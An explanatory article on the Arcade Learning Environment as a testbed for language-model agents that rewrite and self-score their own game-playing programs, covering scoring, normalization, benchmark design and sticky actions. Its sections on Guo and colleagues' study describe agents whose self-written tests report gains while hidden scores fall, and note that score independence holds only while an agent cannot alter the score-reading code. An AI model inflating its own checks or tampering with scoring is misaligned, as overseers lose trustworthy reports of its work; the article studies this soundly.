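# The Arcade Learning Environment as a testbed for agent self-improvement and self-evaluation

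## What the Arcade Learning Environment is and why self-improving agents are tested in it

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that lets a computer program, called an agent, play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the picture on the screen, chooses a joystick movement, and then receives the change in score. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a way to measure general competence, the ability to handle many different tasks without a redesign for each. Its maintainers are still developing it, and the latest version listed in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) is 0.12.0, released on 29 May 2026.

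People often call the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) the Atari Learning Environment by mistake. It is unrelated to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025), a programming benchmark built from contest problems in routing, scheduling and similar optimization tasks.

For most of ALE's history, researchers used it to compare learning algorithms. More recently, they have used it to study agents that rewrite their own game-playing programs over many rounds and judge whether each rewrite helped. An agent may misjudge its own progress, but an outsider can check its judgment against the score, which comes from the game rather than the agent.

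### The interface, one step at a time

ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). That hardware is simple, with a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory, and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An agent plays it, like every ALE game, in a loop. A reset command starts an episode, which is one play of the game from start to end. ALE then returns an observation, by default the screen image, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high with a palette of 128 colours. The current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists two alternatives, a grayscale image and the 128 bytes of memory. When Bellemare and colleagues tried both memory and screen images, the learning agents that read memory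 did no better than those that used the screen, even though memory holds the game's actual state.

The agent responds with an action. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus one button, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, from doing nothing to pushing down and right while firing. Few games need all 18, and by default most ALE games offer only those that have an effect. In Breakout, the paddle moves only sideways and the button serves the ball. The game stays frozen until the agent presses the button, at the start and after each lost life. If the agent never presses it, the score stays at 0 and the episode never ends by itself.

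The console draws 60 frames per second, but ALE usually repeats each action the agent chooses for several frames, a setting called frame skip. Bellemare and colleagues held each action for five frames, which gives twelve decisions per second; the current default is four. Emulating a frame takes far less computation than choosing an action, so with a skip of *k* frames the agent can play roughly *k* times as many games in the same time. Frame skip can also make the agent miss objects that blink. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used a skip of four in every game except Space Invaders, where the blinking lasers were invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame. It used a skip of three for that game to make the lasers visible.

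Once the held frames have passed, ALE returns the result of the step. Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, who test vision-language models on 20 Atari games, write the exchange as one line of code:

`obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action_id)`

The first item is the new observation. The second is the reward, normally the change in score since the previous step, so in Breakout it is zero on most steps and positive when the ball breaks a brick. The third item is true when the game is over, and the fourth is true when a time limit ends the episode early. Time limits are necessary because an agent can stall forever in some games, for example by never serving in Tennis. The last item holds extra information, such as the number of lives left. Losing a life does not end the episode by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, emulation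 stops after an episode ends until the next reset command, so an agent cannot restart a game by accidentally pressing a button.

Another setting, sticky actions, occasionally makes the game repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so memorizing a fixed sequence of moves no longer works.

### Policy, return and seed

A policy is the rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. It often needs more than the latest frame. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their agent the last four frames as input.

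For years, policies for Atari games were nearly always neural networks, whose behaviour is determined by a large set of numerical weights. A programmatic policy instead chooses actions using readable code. A very simple one for Breakout finds the ball and the paddle in the image, then presses RIGHT if the ball is to the right of the paddle and LEFT if it is to the left. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026) describes much more elaborate policies that predict where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls and detect when the ball is stuck in a loop that hits no new bricks.

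The return is the total reward of one episode. If $S_t$ is the score after step $t$, and the reward is $r_t = S_t - S_{t-1}$, the intermediate scores cancel and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = S_T - S_0,$$

which is simply the final score when the game starts at zero. Learning algorithms often work with a modified quantity. Many discount the future, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, because score scales differ so much between games; their agent could not tell a big prize from a small one. They still reported the ordinary game score. So even in the early work, the number that drove learning and the number that measured success were different things.

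A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating a run with the same seed, settings and actions gives the same result. According to the Farama Foundation, ALE itself has been fully deterministic since version 0.7.0. Researchers repeat a test with several seeds to check whether a good score was luck.

### What self-improvement and self-evaluation mean on Atari

Self-improvement in the recent experiments has a narrower meaning than learning in general. The agent changes its own policy over repeated rounds, using feedback from play, and has some part in deciding whether the change was good. In the setup Weng calls heuristic learning, the agent is a language model with fixed weights that writes a program to play the game. It runs the program for full episodes, records the scores, looks at replays to see what went wrong, edits the program and runs it again. In AtariBench,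 by contrast, the model itself looks at the frames and picks each move while the game waits.

Self-evaluation is the agent's own measurement of how well its policy plays, usually a number from tests that it wrote. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, put such tests under direct examination, and their experiment has the parts that any study of this kind needs:

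- A game, which supplies the task and the true score.
- An improvement loop. In each round the agent reads its feedback, edits the current program (the incumbent) and proposes the result (the candidate) as a replacement.
- A self-score, the result on tests that the agent writes or maintains itself.
- A hidden score, the mean return in an evaluation that the agent cannot see. Guo and colleagues use five seeds with six episodes each.
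- An acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. It may trust the self-score, or it may rely on an audit, a small evaluation that the experimenters run.

When the self-score is high but the hidden score is low or falling, Guo and colleagues call the disagreement the verifier–deployment gap. Measuring it requires both scores, because researchers with only the self-score can't tell whether the agent got better or the test got easier.

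### Why Atari suits this kind of experiment

Bellemare and colleagues wanted test tasks that were varied, interesting, and made by an independent party, so that the experimenters' own preferences could not influence them. Independence matters most for self-evaluation. The designers of Breakout decided what a brick was worth long before language models existed, and an agent cannot change that value by rewriting its own tests. This protection lasts only while the agent cannot alter the code that reads the score, and even an accurate score does not always reflect the intended skill. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier evolutionary method that practised repeatedly against the same deterministic sequence and found ways to exploit design flaws in several games.

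Runs are also fast. ALE in its 2012 form could emulate up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times faster than the real console. Five minutes of play is 18,000 frames, which takes three seconds to emulate at that speed, and thirty such episodes take a minute and a half. The agent's own computation adds to this, but it can be small for a short program. Weng came to the subject while looking for scripted players to test game software automatically, because running a neural network every time cost too much. Newer versions of ALE can run many copies of a game in parallel. They can also save the full state of a game and return to it, which helps an agent study the moment before a mistake.

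ALE also supports more than a hundred games, all through the same loop of observation, action and reward, so researchers can move an experiment from Breakout to Pong by changing little more than the game's name. This helps them catch methods that work only on the games used for tuning. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and tested them on fifty others. One of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest.

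The simplicity of the games also helps. Fu and colleagues chose Atari partly because most models make so little progress in large modern games that their scores barely differ. A study of self-improvement also needs scores that differ, because if every version of a program scores near zero, the agent has no progress to misjudge.

Finally, a new score can be compared with existing ones. In Breakout, random play scores about 1.7, the human reference score is 30.5, a neural network averaged 168 in 2013, and the maximum is 864. Evaluation settings vary from paper to paper, so these comparisons are rough, but a program that scores 19 has clearly learned something and could still improve a great deal.

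### The human-normalized score

Raw scores do not compare across games. A score of 300 is superb in Breakout and close to random play in Alien. The usual remedy is to rescale each game so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Atari-5* (2022) lists the two reference values for each of the 57 games that researchers conventionally use. For Breakout they are 1.7 (after rounding) and 30.5. The best of the seven language models that Guo and colleagues ran without an acceptance gate wrote Breakout programs with a mean hidden score of 19.1. That gives

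$$\frac{19.1 - 1.7}{30.5 - 1.7} = \frac{17.4}{28.8} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60 percent of the way from random play to the human reference. A program that never serves the ball gets (0 − 1.7)/28.8, about −0.06, slightly worse than random. Many papers multiply by 100 and write percentages.

Normalized scores can exceed 1, and the maximum depends on the game. A perfect 864 in Breakout gives about 29.9. In Skiing, where all scores are negative, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for the best possible run, so the maximum is only about 1.08. Averages over many games therefore favor agents with very high scores on a few of them. MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game, had a higher mean than Agent57 (5,662 percent against 4,766), although MuZero beat the human reference on 51 games and Agent57 beat it on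 all 57. For this reason Badia and colleagues also report a capped version, which counts anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0.

The human scores used to normalize Atari results also deserve some suspicion, because "human level" means the level of one particular set of recorded scores. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited averaged 156 points, a figure they never meant as a serious benchmark. Guo and colleagues use the current reference of 42,054.7. The 2013 network of Mnih and colleagues averaged 1,705. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 1, that is about 33 using the beginner's score (and Bellemare and colleagues' random score of 108) but about 0.04 using the current reference. Even the current references may understate what people can do, as Badia and colleagues acknowledge.

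### History of the benchmark

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues tested the first learning agents in ALE, which relied on hand-designed image features and beat trivial baselines such as random play on 40 of 55 games. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues presented the deep Q-network, a neural network that takes raw pixels as input and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported results on 49 games in *From Pixels to Actions*, with more than 75 percent of a professional tester's normalized score on over half of them. The design was the same for every game, but each game needed its own training, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one could not play another well. As ALE spread, research groups began to measure performance in different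 ways, a problem documented in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* by Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017). In 2020, Agent57, from Badia and colleagues at DeepMind, became the first agent of its kind to pass the human reference on all 57 games. The last game it passed was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. Later work greatly reduced the number of frames needed. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reached 861,781 points in Asterix after 200 million frames, against 763,477 for Agent57 after 90 billion, though in Alien it was still far behind, with 41,049 against 252,890.

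## What each game asks of an agent and what its score can show

Guo and colleagues ran their self-improvement experiment on five games: Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Some of these games' scores are much more informative than others. A program that gets worse at Breakout usually loses points at once, but one that gets worse at Pong may lose none because it was already losing every rally. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is not among the five, an agent can make real progress and still score zero.

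The table combines reference scores from *Atari-5* with the hidden scores that seven language models' final programs reached when Guo and colleagues ran them without an acceptance gate. The human scores come from the Agent57 paper and differ from the professional tester's 2015 scores. A dash means any maximum score is too high to matter for these programs.

| Game | Lowest possible | Random play | Human reference | Highest possible | Seven models' programs |
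|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 0 to 19.1 |
| Pong | −21 | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | −21 to −16.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | – | 180 to 1,572.3 |
| Space Invaders | 0 | 148.3 | 1,668.7 | – | 0 to 310 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | – | 0 to 110 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,753.3 | – | not tested |

### Breakout

According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, the player gets five lives to knock down the wall, and a brick's value depends on its colour. The two lowest rows are worth 1 point per brick, the middle two 4 and the top two 7. With 18 bricks in a row, a full wall gives 18 × 2 × (1 + 4 + 7) = 432 points. The game has two walls, so the maximum score is 864.

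Breakout mainly requires the program to work out where the ball will come down and get the paddle there in time. Early in a game, nearly every successful return breaks a brick, so the score is roughly a count of returns, weighted by the row of the brick. This makes Breakout the best of the six games for catching a bad edit. If an edit swaps left and right, a program that used to score 19 soon misses all five balls and scores 1 or 2, so the fault shows up in a single episode.

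The score is less useful for finding out why a program failed. A program that serves only once freezes after its first miss and scores nothing more, so its score can match that of a program that served five times and played badly. Researchers can tell the two apart by episode length, because the frozen game runs until the time limit. A program with a decent score can also have a fault. Weng's agent eventually improved its program to a score of 864, but an earlier version stalled at 387 because it kept returning the ball along a path that hit no new bricks.

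### Pong

Pong is table tennis against a computer-controlled paddle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the player gains points when the ball passes the opponent and loses them when it passes the player's own paddle. Each rally is worth one point and the first side to reach 21 wins, so final scores run from −21 to 21. The program must track and return the ball, as in Breakout, and also get it past an opponent that returns most shots.

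In Pong, random play loses 21 points and wins 0.29 per game on average. If the points it wins arrive independently, about three quarters of random games (e^−0.29 ≈ 0.75) end at exactly −21, so one game at −21 is no evidence that a program differs from chance. Thirty straight games at −21 would be evidence, because random play would produce such a run about once in 6,000 attempts. But it would show only that the program hits the ball by accident less often than random play does.

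Six of the seven models in Guo and colleagues' table finished at −21.0, the lowest possible score in Pong. One of those six programs might nearly reach the ball and another might never move, yet they would score the same. A bad edit to any of them could not lower its score. But if a program already wins 21–0, an edit that breaks its tracking can lower its score by 42 points in one game.

### Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders

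Ms. Pac-Man requires route planning. The player guides Ms. Pac-Man through a maze to eat dots while ghosts chase her, and a power pellet briefly lets her eat the ghosts for large bonuses. Each dot is worth 10 points, so a program that wanders aimlessly still scores about 300. Two of the seven final programs scored less (180 and 204), which can happen if a program keeps pushing against a wall.

Bad edits are slow to show up in Ms. Pac-Man scores. A program with broken ghost avoidance still eats dots until the ghosts catch it, and one lucky chase can score more than many dots. Results also vary widely between runs of the whole improvement loop. When Guo and colleagues ran it three times with Gemini-3-Flash, the final programs averaged 1,572 points, but the best and worst were about 3,300 points apart. Comparing two models on this game from one run each would therefore show very little.

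In Space Invaders, the player moves sideways under rows of descending aliens, shoots them and dodges their fire. In the two-player version documented in Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders*, each alien is worth 5 to 30 points, with more for those that start higher up, and the game ends after three hits. In the single-player game, a full wave has six rows of six aliens and is worth 630 points.

Random play scores 148 in Space Invaders because shots fired at random hit something fairly often. A score of 0 is therefore a clear sign that a program is faulty, and the program that Qwen3.6-Plus wrote scored 0. Smaller faults are harder to detect. The best program averaged 310, about half a wave, and a small error in aiming or dodging would lower its count by a few aliens per game, which is easy to mistake for bad luck.

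### Seaquest

The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The scoring rules on the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page reward doing all of this together, again and again:

- A shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first. The value rises by 10 each time the player surfaces with six divers, up to 90.
- A rescued diver is worth 50 points at first, then 50 more after each surfacing, up to 1,000.
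- Leftover oxygen earns a bonus at the surface, and every 10,000 points brings an extra submarine.

In Seaquest, the first load of six divers is worth 300 points and the tenth is worth 3,000. Random play gets about three kills, while matching the human reference score of 42,054.7 through kills alone would take more than 2,100 at their starting value. A good player must therefore get most of that score from repeated rescues.

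None of the seven models came close to the rescue cycle. The best program scored 110, which is 0.1 percent of the way from random play to the human reference, and three programs scored 0. Scores this low depend on a handful of torpedoes. An edit could ruin a program's handling of oxygen without changing its score, because the submarine usually sinks for some other reason first. The score has ample room to rise, since the score field in JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment*, a reimplementation of the game, goes up to 999,999.

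### Montezuma's Revenge

According to the Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge* page, the aim is to reach a treasure through a maze of chambers while avoiding deadly creatures and collecting useful tools. The first reward is for picking up a key, which takes a long and precise sequence of jumps and climbs that random play never completes.

A program that almost reaches the key therefore scores 0, the same as one that stands still. Weng's agent cut its distance to the key from 72 to 28 in one search without earning a point, though a later run found a fixed route worth 400. Until a program reaches the key, its score doesn't show whether it is getting better or worse. An agent trying to improve has to invent another measure, such as distance to the key, so it is again relying on a measure it made itself.

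### Why the range of the score matters

When many players of different ability all get the lowest score, researchers call it a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top. One way to compare the floors is to ask how far below random play a program can fall, as a fraction of the distance from random play to the human reference:

$$\text{room below random} = \frac{\text{random} - \text{lowest}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

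This gives about 0.10 for Space Invaders, 0.06 for Breakout, 0.05 for Ms. Pac-Man, 0.008 for Pong, 0.002 for Seaquest and 0 for Montezuma's Revenge. In all six games, complete failure looks almost the same as random play on the human-normalized scale. In Breakout and Space Invaders the difference is still clear from the raw score, since a mean of 0 over thirty episodes is worse than random play would produce. In Pong even the raw scores differ by only 0.3.

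This affects how to read one of Guo and colleagues' headline figures, that 15 of the 35 final programs scored below random play. Six of those 15 are Pong programs that scored −21. They did fail, but "below random" makes their failure sound more distinctive than it is. Without Pong, the count would be nine of 28, which is still a lot.

A floor also limits which failures an experiment can detect, because a program at the floor has no measurable skill to lose. Pong and Seaquest can show that these models failed to write a good program. Breakout is much better for studying how an agent damages a program that used to work, because most of the models scored well above 1.7 and could still have scored hundreds of points more.

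Pong is too hard for most of the language models' programs but too easy for most trained networks, so its scores separate neither group well. *Atari-5* found that Pong scores are nearly useless for predicting how good a learning algorithm is across all 57 games, most likely because the maximum score is low and most algorithms reach it easily. The same is true of Tennis and Surround.

### AtariBench and its tests of whether a game separates models

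For AtariBench (November 2026), in which a model picks the moves itself, Fu and colleagues checked directly whether each game separates good players from bad ones. They chose 20 games by three criteria. Motion had to matter, which excluded board and card games. A person who knew the rules had to be able to work out the controls and scoring from a 30-second clip, which they checked by playing every game themselves. They also avoided near-duplicates, so they included Pac-Man but not Ms. Pac-Man.

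| Group | Games | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter (11) | Air Raid, Assault, Beam Rider, Demon Attack, Laser Gates, Name This Game, Phoenix, River Raid, Robotank, Seaquest, Time Pilot | aiming, avoidance, interception, navigation |
| Sports (3) | Boxing, Fishing Derby, Tennis | rhythm, judging depth, timing |
| Action (4) | Breakout, Freeway, Gopher, Journey Escape | rebounds, finding gaps, quick reactions, steering |
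| Maze (2) | Pac-Man, Q*bert | route planning |

They also rated each game by number of goals, joystick directions, frequency of reward, visual clutter and the need for exact timing. Breakout has one goal, sideways movement and little clutter. Seaquest has three goals, movement in every direction and a lot of clutter. They classed rewards as frequent in 17 games, including Seaquest, and sparse in Freeway, Tennis and Time Pilot. The "frequent" label fits the first 30 seconds of Seaquest, when there is plenty to shoot, better than the long stretch of diver rescues that follows.

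AtariBench includes only two games from the earlier table, Breakout and Seaquest. Pac-Man scores can't be compared directly with Ms. Pac-Man scores, because a dot in the Atari 2600 version of Pac-Man is worth one point, according to Arcade History's *Pac-Man*.

Each model setting played every game ten times, with seeds 0 to 9 and sticky actions off. A run lasted 30 seconds of game time at ten actions per second, and the model could choose up to ten actions before seeing the result. It received the current frame, its three most recent turns, the last three turns that had earned or lost points, and short text notices about rewards and lost lives. If the game ended early, it restarted at once and the clock kept running.

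#### Why the runs last 30 seconds

Fu and colleagues originally let models play until the game was over. They switched to 30-second runs because the length of a full game depends on how cautiously the model plays, and because full-game scores were noisier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the switch cut the standard deviation between runs from 36.3 to 13.7 in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix. Average scores also changed, but the standard deviation fell even relative to the average.

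Their evidence about caution is weaker, so the reduction in noise is the better argument for a fixed time. When they added a warning to the Phoenix instructions that avoiding bombs was the top priority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4, a small change given that single runs vary by about 100 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about survival less often after the warning (in 16 of 100 sampled traces, down from 34), and its score barely changed.

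Thirty seconds is short for studying self-improvement, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in Breakout in one setting, so such runs could not reveal a fault that appears at 387 points. Short runs make sense when every move needs a paid call to a large model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 runs took about 28,000 calls and cost an estimated $522, whereas a program plays a full episode almost for free.

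#### The three tests

Fu and colleagues then asked whether the scores in each game differed by more than chance would explain. Two of their tests use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group.

- **Best model against random play.** The best setting must beat random play with *d* of at least 0.8, and the difference must be statistically significant.
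- **Top quarter against bottom quarter.** The best-scoring quarter of model settings must beat the worst-scoring quarter with *d* of at least 0.8.
- **All settings together.** Differences between settings, with random play included, must be statistically significant and explain at least 14 percent of the variation in scores.

A game counts as strongly separable if it passes at least two tests and weakly separable if it passes only one. Of the 20 games, 18 are strongly separable and two are weakly separable.

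Comparing the top and bottom quarters is a lenient test, because sorting settings by score creates a gap even when they are all equally good. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of a single run, and the top and bottom quarters of a bell curve average 1.27 standard deviations above and below the middle. Luck alone would therefore produce a *d* of about 2 × 1.27 × 0.32 ≈ 0.8, which is the threshold. Comparing the best setting with random play is also somewhat lenient, because the statistical correction covers the 20 games but not the choice of setting. Testing all the settings together avoids both problems, so it deserves the most weight.

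A game can also pass the tests without separating every pair of models, since one strong model among many weak ones may be enough for it to pass.

#### What the models scored

Fu and colleagues tested nine models: three from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and its Mini version), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1. They ran several at more than one level of reasoning effort, but more reasoning did not reliably improve performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play stayed near the bottom.

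Fu and colleagues also ran neural networks that other researchers had trained on one game each. These networks were publicly available for 16 of the 20 games, and they ranked first in 14 of those under the same 30-second rules. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, 2024) had already reported a similar order, with language models ahead of random play but behind humans and trained agents.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from perceiving motion. On 60 multiple-choice questions about game frames, accuracy ranged from 61 to 100 percent when the question was about what was on the screen, but only from 47 to 74 percent when it was about which way things were moving. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. A low AtariBench score may therefore reflect errors in perception more than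 poor strategy. A program that reads the ball's position from the console's memory avoids this difficulty, so a model's AtariBench rank is a poor guide to how well it would write such a program.

All of these companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol only to judge the other models' mistakes and did not report game scores for it. It answered 93 percent of the same questions correctly, compared with 86.3 percent for the best model in the ranking.

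### Choosing a few games to stand for all 57

Testing on every game is expensive. *Atari-5* estimates that reproducing one full run of Agent57 would cost between $30,000 and $110,000 in rented computing. Researchers had long tested on a handful of games instead, but picked them by habit. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter looked for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57.

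They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each with scores on at least 40 games. Because normalized scores differ by orders of magnitude between games, they first compressed each score *x* (in percent) with a logarithm:

$$\phi(x) = \log_{10}(1 + \max(0, x))$$

They then tried every eligible set of five games, fitting a weighted sum of the five compressed scores to the compressed median. They kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. That set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, and its scores predict the median to within about 10 percent.

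The seven games of the original deep Q-network paper did much worse, with an error of about 39 percent, while Name This Game alone had an error of 27 percent. This matters for self-improvement research because four of Guo and colleagues' five games (Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) come from that old set, and none of the five is in Atari-5. Their results may well hold on other games, but these five games are weak evidence that they do.

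Atari-5 would not fully fix this. Its formula turns every score below random play into 0, which hides the difference between a program that plays at random level and one that plays worse. That difference matters for studying how agents ruin their own programs, though it hardly matters for ranking learning algorithms. The 62 algorithms also include no language models that write code, and games whose scores predict one another for neural networks may not do so for programs.

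Atari-5's estimates can be inaccurate even for learning algorithms. On a later paper outside the original data, it underestimated the median scores of four algorithms by 19 percent on average, possibly because that paper used different game settings. Its ranking of the algorithms was more accurate, with only two swapping places, and their scores were nearly equal.

Scores on the five games also poorly predict how an algorithm will do in games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. *Atari-5* recommends testing those games separately.

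## Measuring an agent's true score: randomness, hidden seeds and sampling error

A hidden score can mislead even when the agent has no access to the test. The program may have memorized one fixed run of the game, so its score does not carry over to other runs. Or the researchers may have played so few games, or repeated the whole experiment so few times, that luck explains the result.

### Why a memorized sequence can score well

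The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness. Machado and colleagues explain that the contents of the console's memory and the position of the joystick determine what happens next, and that in ALE's original form each game always starts from the same state. Anyone who pressed the same buttons on the same frames of Space Invaders would therefore face the same shots from the aliens, even though the shots look random.

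People can't play a game from a memorized list of actions, because it would take hundreds of button presses accurate to a sixtieth of a second. A program can store the list and play each action at its set time without using the screen. Engineers call this an open-loop policy, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action from what it observes. If the game never varies, a high score could come from either kind of policy.

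To see how far memorization can go, Machado and colleagues tested a method called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried as a branching tree. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once at a given point in the tree shows exactly what follows. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally inserting a random action, and switches to the new branch if it scores higher. It learns nothing about the objects in a game, such as aliens or sharks, and it treats two identical screens as unrelated if different sequences of actions led to them.

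After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, about twice as many as the deep Q-network. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. It did badly in Freeway, where points are rare and a random change seldom earns one.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy is to make the controller slightly unreliable. If the agent chooses action $a$ at step $t$, the game executes

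$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ \text{the previously executed action} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25 and ran the same five games again. The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions. The linear learner is a simpler method that uses hand-designed image features.

| Game | Brute | Linear learner | Deep Q-network |
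|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In Space Invaders the Brute fell to 148, the average score of random play. In Seaquest it fell to 81, barely above random play's 68.4. The two learners lost much less, although the linear learner still dropped nearly 20 percent in Asterix and Space Invaders.

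Sticky actions also make some games harder for agents that have memorized nothing. Of the 60 games Machado and colleagues tested, both learners did worse than in earlier published results in only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Two of those are among the five games that Guo and colleagues used. An agent may therefore score lower in Breakout with sticky actions just because the paddle sometimes arrives late.

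The game makes a new random draw on every frame, even while it holds an action for several frames, so the old action continues for exactly $k$ more frames with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped.) With $\varsigma = 0.25$ the delays are short, averaging a third of a frame, and only one action in 256 fails to start within four frames. A closed-loop policy can detect that the paddle is late and correct for it.

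A memorized sequence has no way to correct itself. Suppose it contains 86 button changes, as many as there are moves in the fixed route that Weng's agent found in Montezuma's Revenge, and each must take effect on exactly the right frame. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.75^{86} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about 2 in 100 billion. Real sequences usually have some slack. If every change could be one frame late, the chance would be $(1 - 0.25^2)^{86}$, about 0.4 percent, and with two frames of slack it would be about 26 percent. Sticky actions are thus very good at exposing sequences that depend on exact timing and less good at exposing loose ones.

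### Other ways to vary the game

A common earlier remedy for determinism makes the agent wait for a random number of frames, usually up to 30, before it starts to play. This defeats the simplest memorized sequences, but the game is still deterministic after the wait, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. In Freeway the wait has no effect.

Another option is to start each test from a position that a person reached while playing. Scores then depend on which positions the researchers picked. For instance, an agent that starts late in a game of Pong may be unable to score the full 21 points.

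Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is harsher than sticky actions. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life with a single hop over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the dangerous hop and will probably be safe.

Machado and colleagues also gave ALE access to the console's game modes and difficulty levels, which players once selected with switches. These settings change the rules or the behaviour of objects, so one cartridge supplies several closely related games. Machado and colleagues proposed using the settings to study whether skill in one version carries over to another. Changing the settings could also reveal that a program's constants fit only the default version, a flaw that sticky actions might miss. But a harder mode lowers everyone's score, so researchers would first need to measure the scores of random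 play and a good reference player in that mode.

### What recent studies chose

ALE's settings are easy to leave out of a paper, but they can change scores substantially. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) found this for the frame skip, the number of stacked frames and the set of allowed actions when training deep Q-networks.

Treating a lost life as the end of an episode also made a large difference. The software libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium leave this option off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on, so two groups that both report "default settings" may have run different experiments. If the option stays on during testing, a Breakout episode has one ball instead of five.

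Small conveniences in the setup can also affect scores. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve Python programs for eight Atari games. Their Breakout setup serves the first ball automatically, so even a program that never presses the button can score a few points.

The table compares their settings with those of five other studies. Two of these are new here. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had language models write control programs for 27 tasks, of which Pong is the only Atari game. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, trained neural networks on 57 games. (Their co-author is Shichao Weng, not the Jiayi Weng of heuristic learning.)

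| Study | Sticky actions | Games behind each score | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng | off | 3 for the final Breakout program | 3 per game and input type |
| Nie and colleagues | off | 1 to 10, depending on the game | 5 per game |
| Fu and colleagues | off | 10 runs of 30 seconds | the same 10 runs |
| Guo and colleagues | hidden evaluation uses changed dynamics, such as sticky actions | 30 | 3 in the main Breakout test |
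| Zheng and colleagues | 0.25 | a fixed set of test seeds | 1 per model |
| Lu and colleagues | on | average of the last 100 logged scores | 3 per game |

With sticky actions off, a score shows that a program can reach that number when the game unfolds in one particular way. Weng's final Breakout program scored 864 in all three episodes. If nothing else in the setup was random, those episodes were the same game played three times, so they confirm that the result is reproducible but not that the program is robust. The program calculates where the ball will land rather than just replaying a memorized list of actions. But it also contains a two-pixel correction for a one-step delay between the action and the paddle's movement, and sticky actions would make that delay vary.

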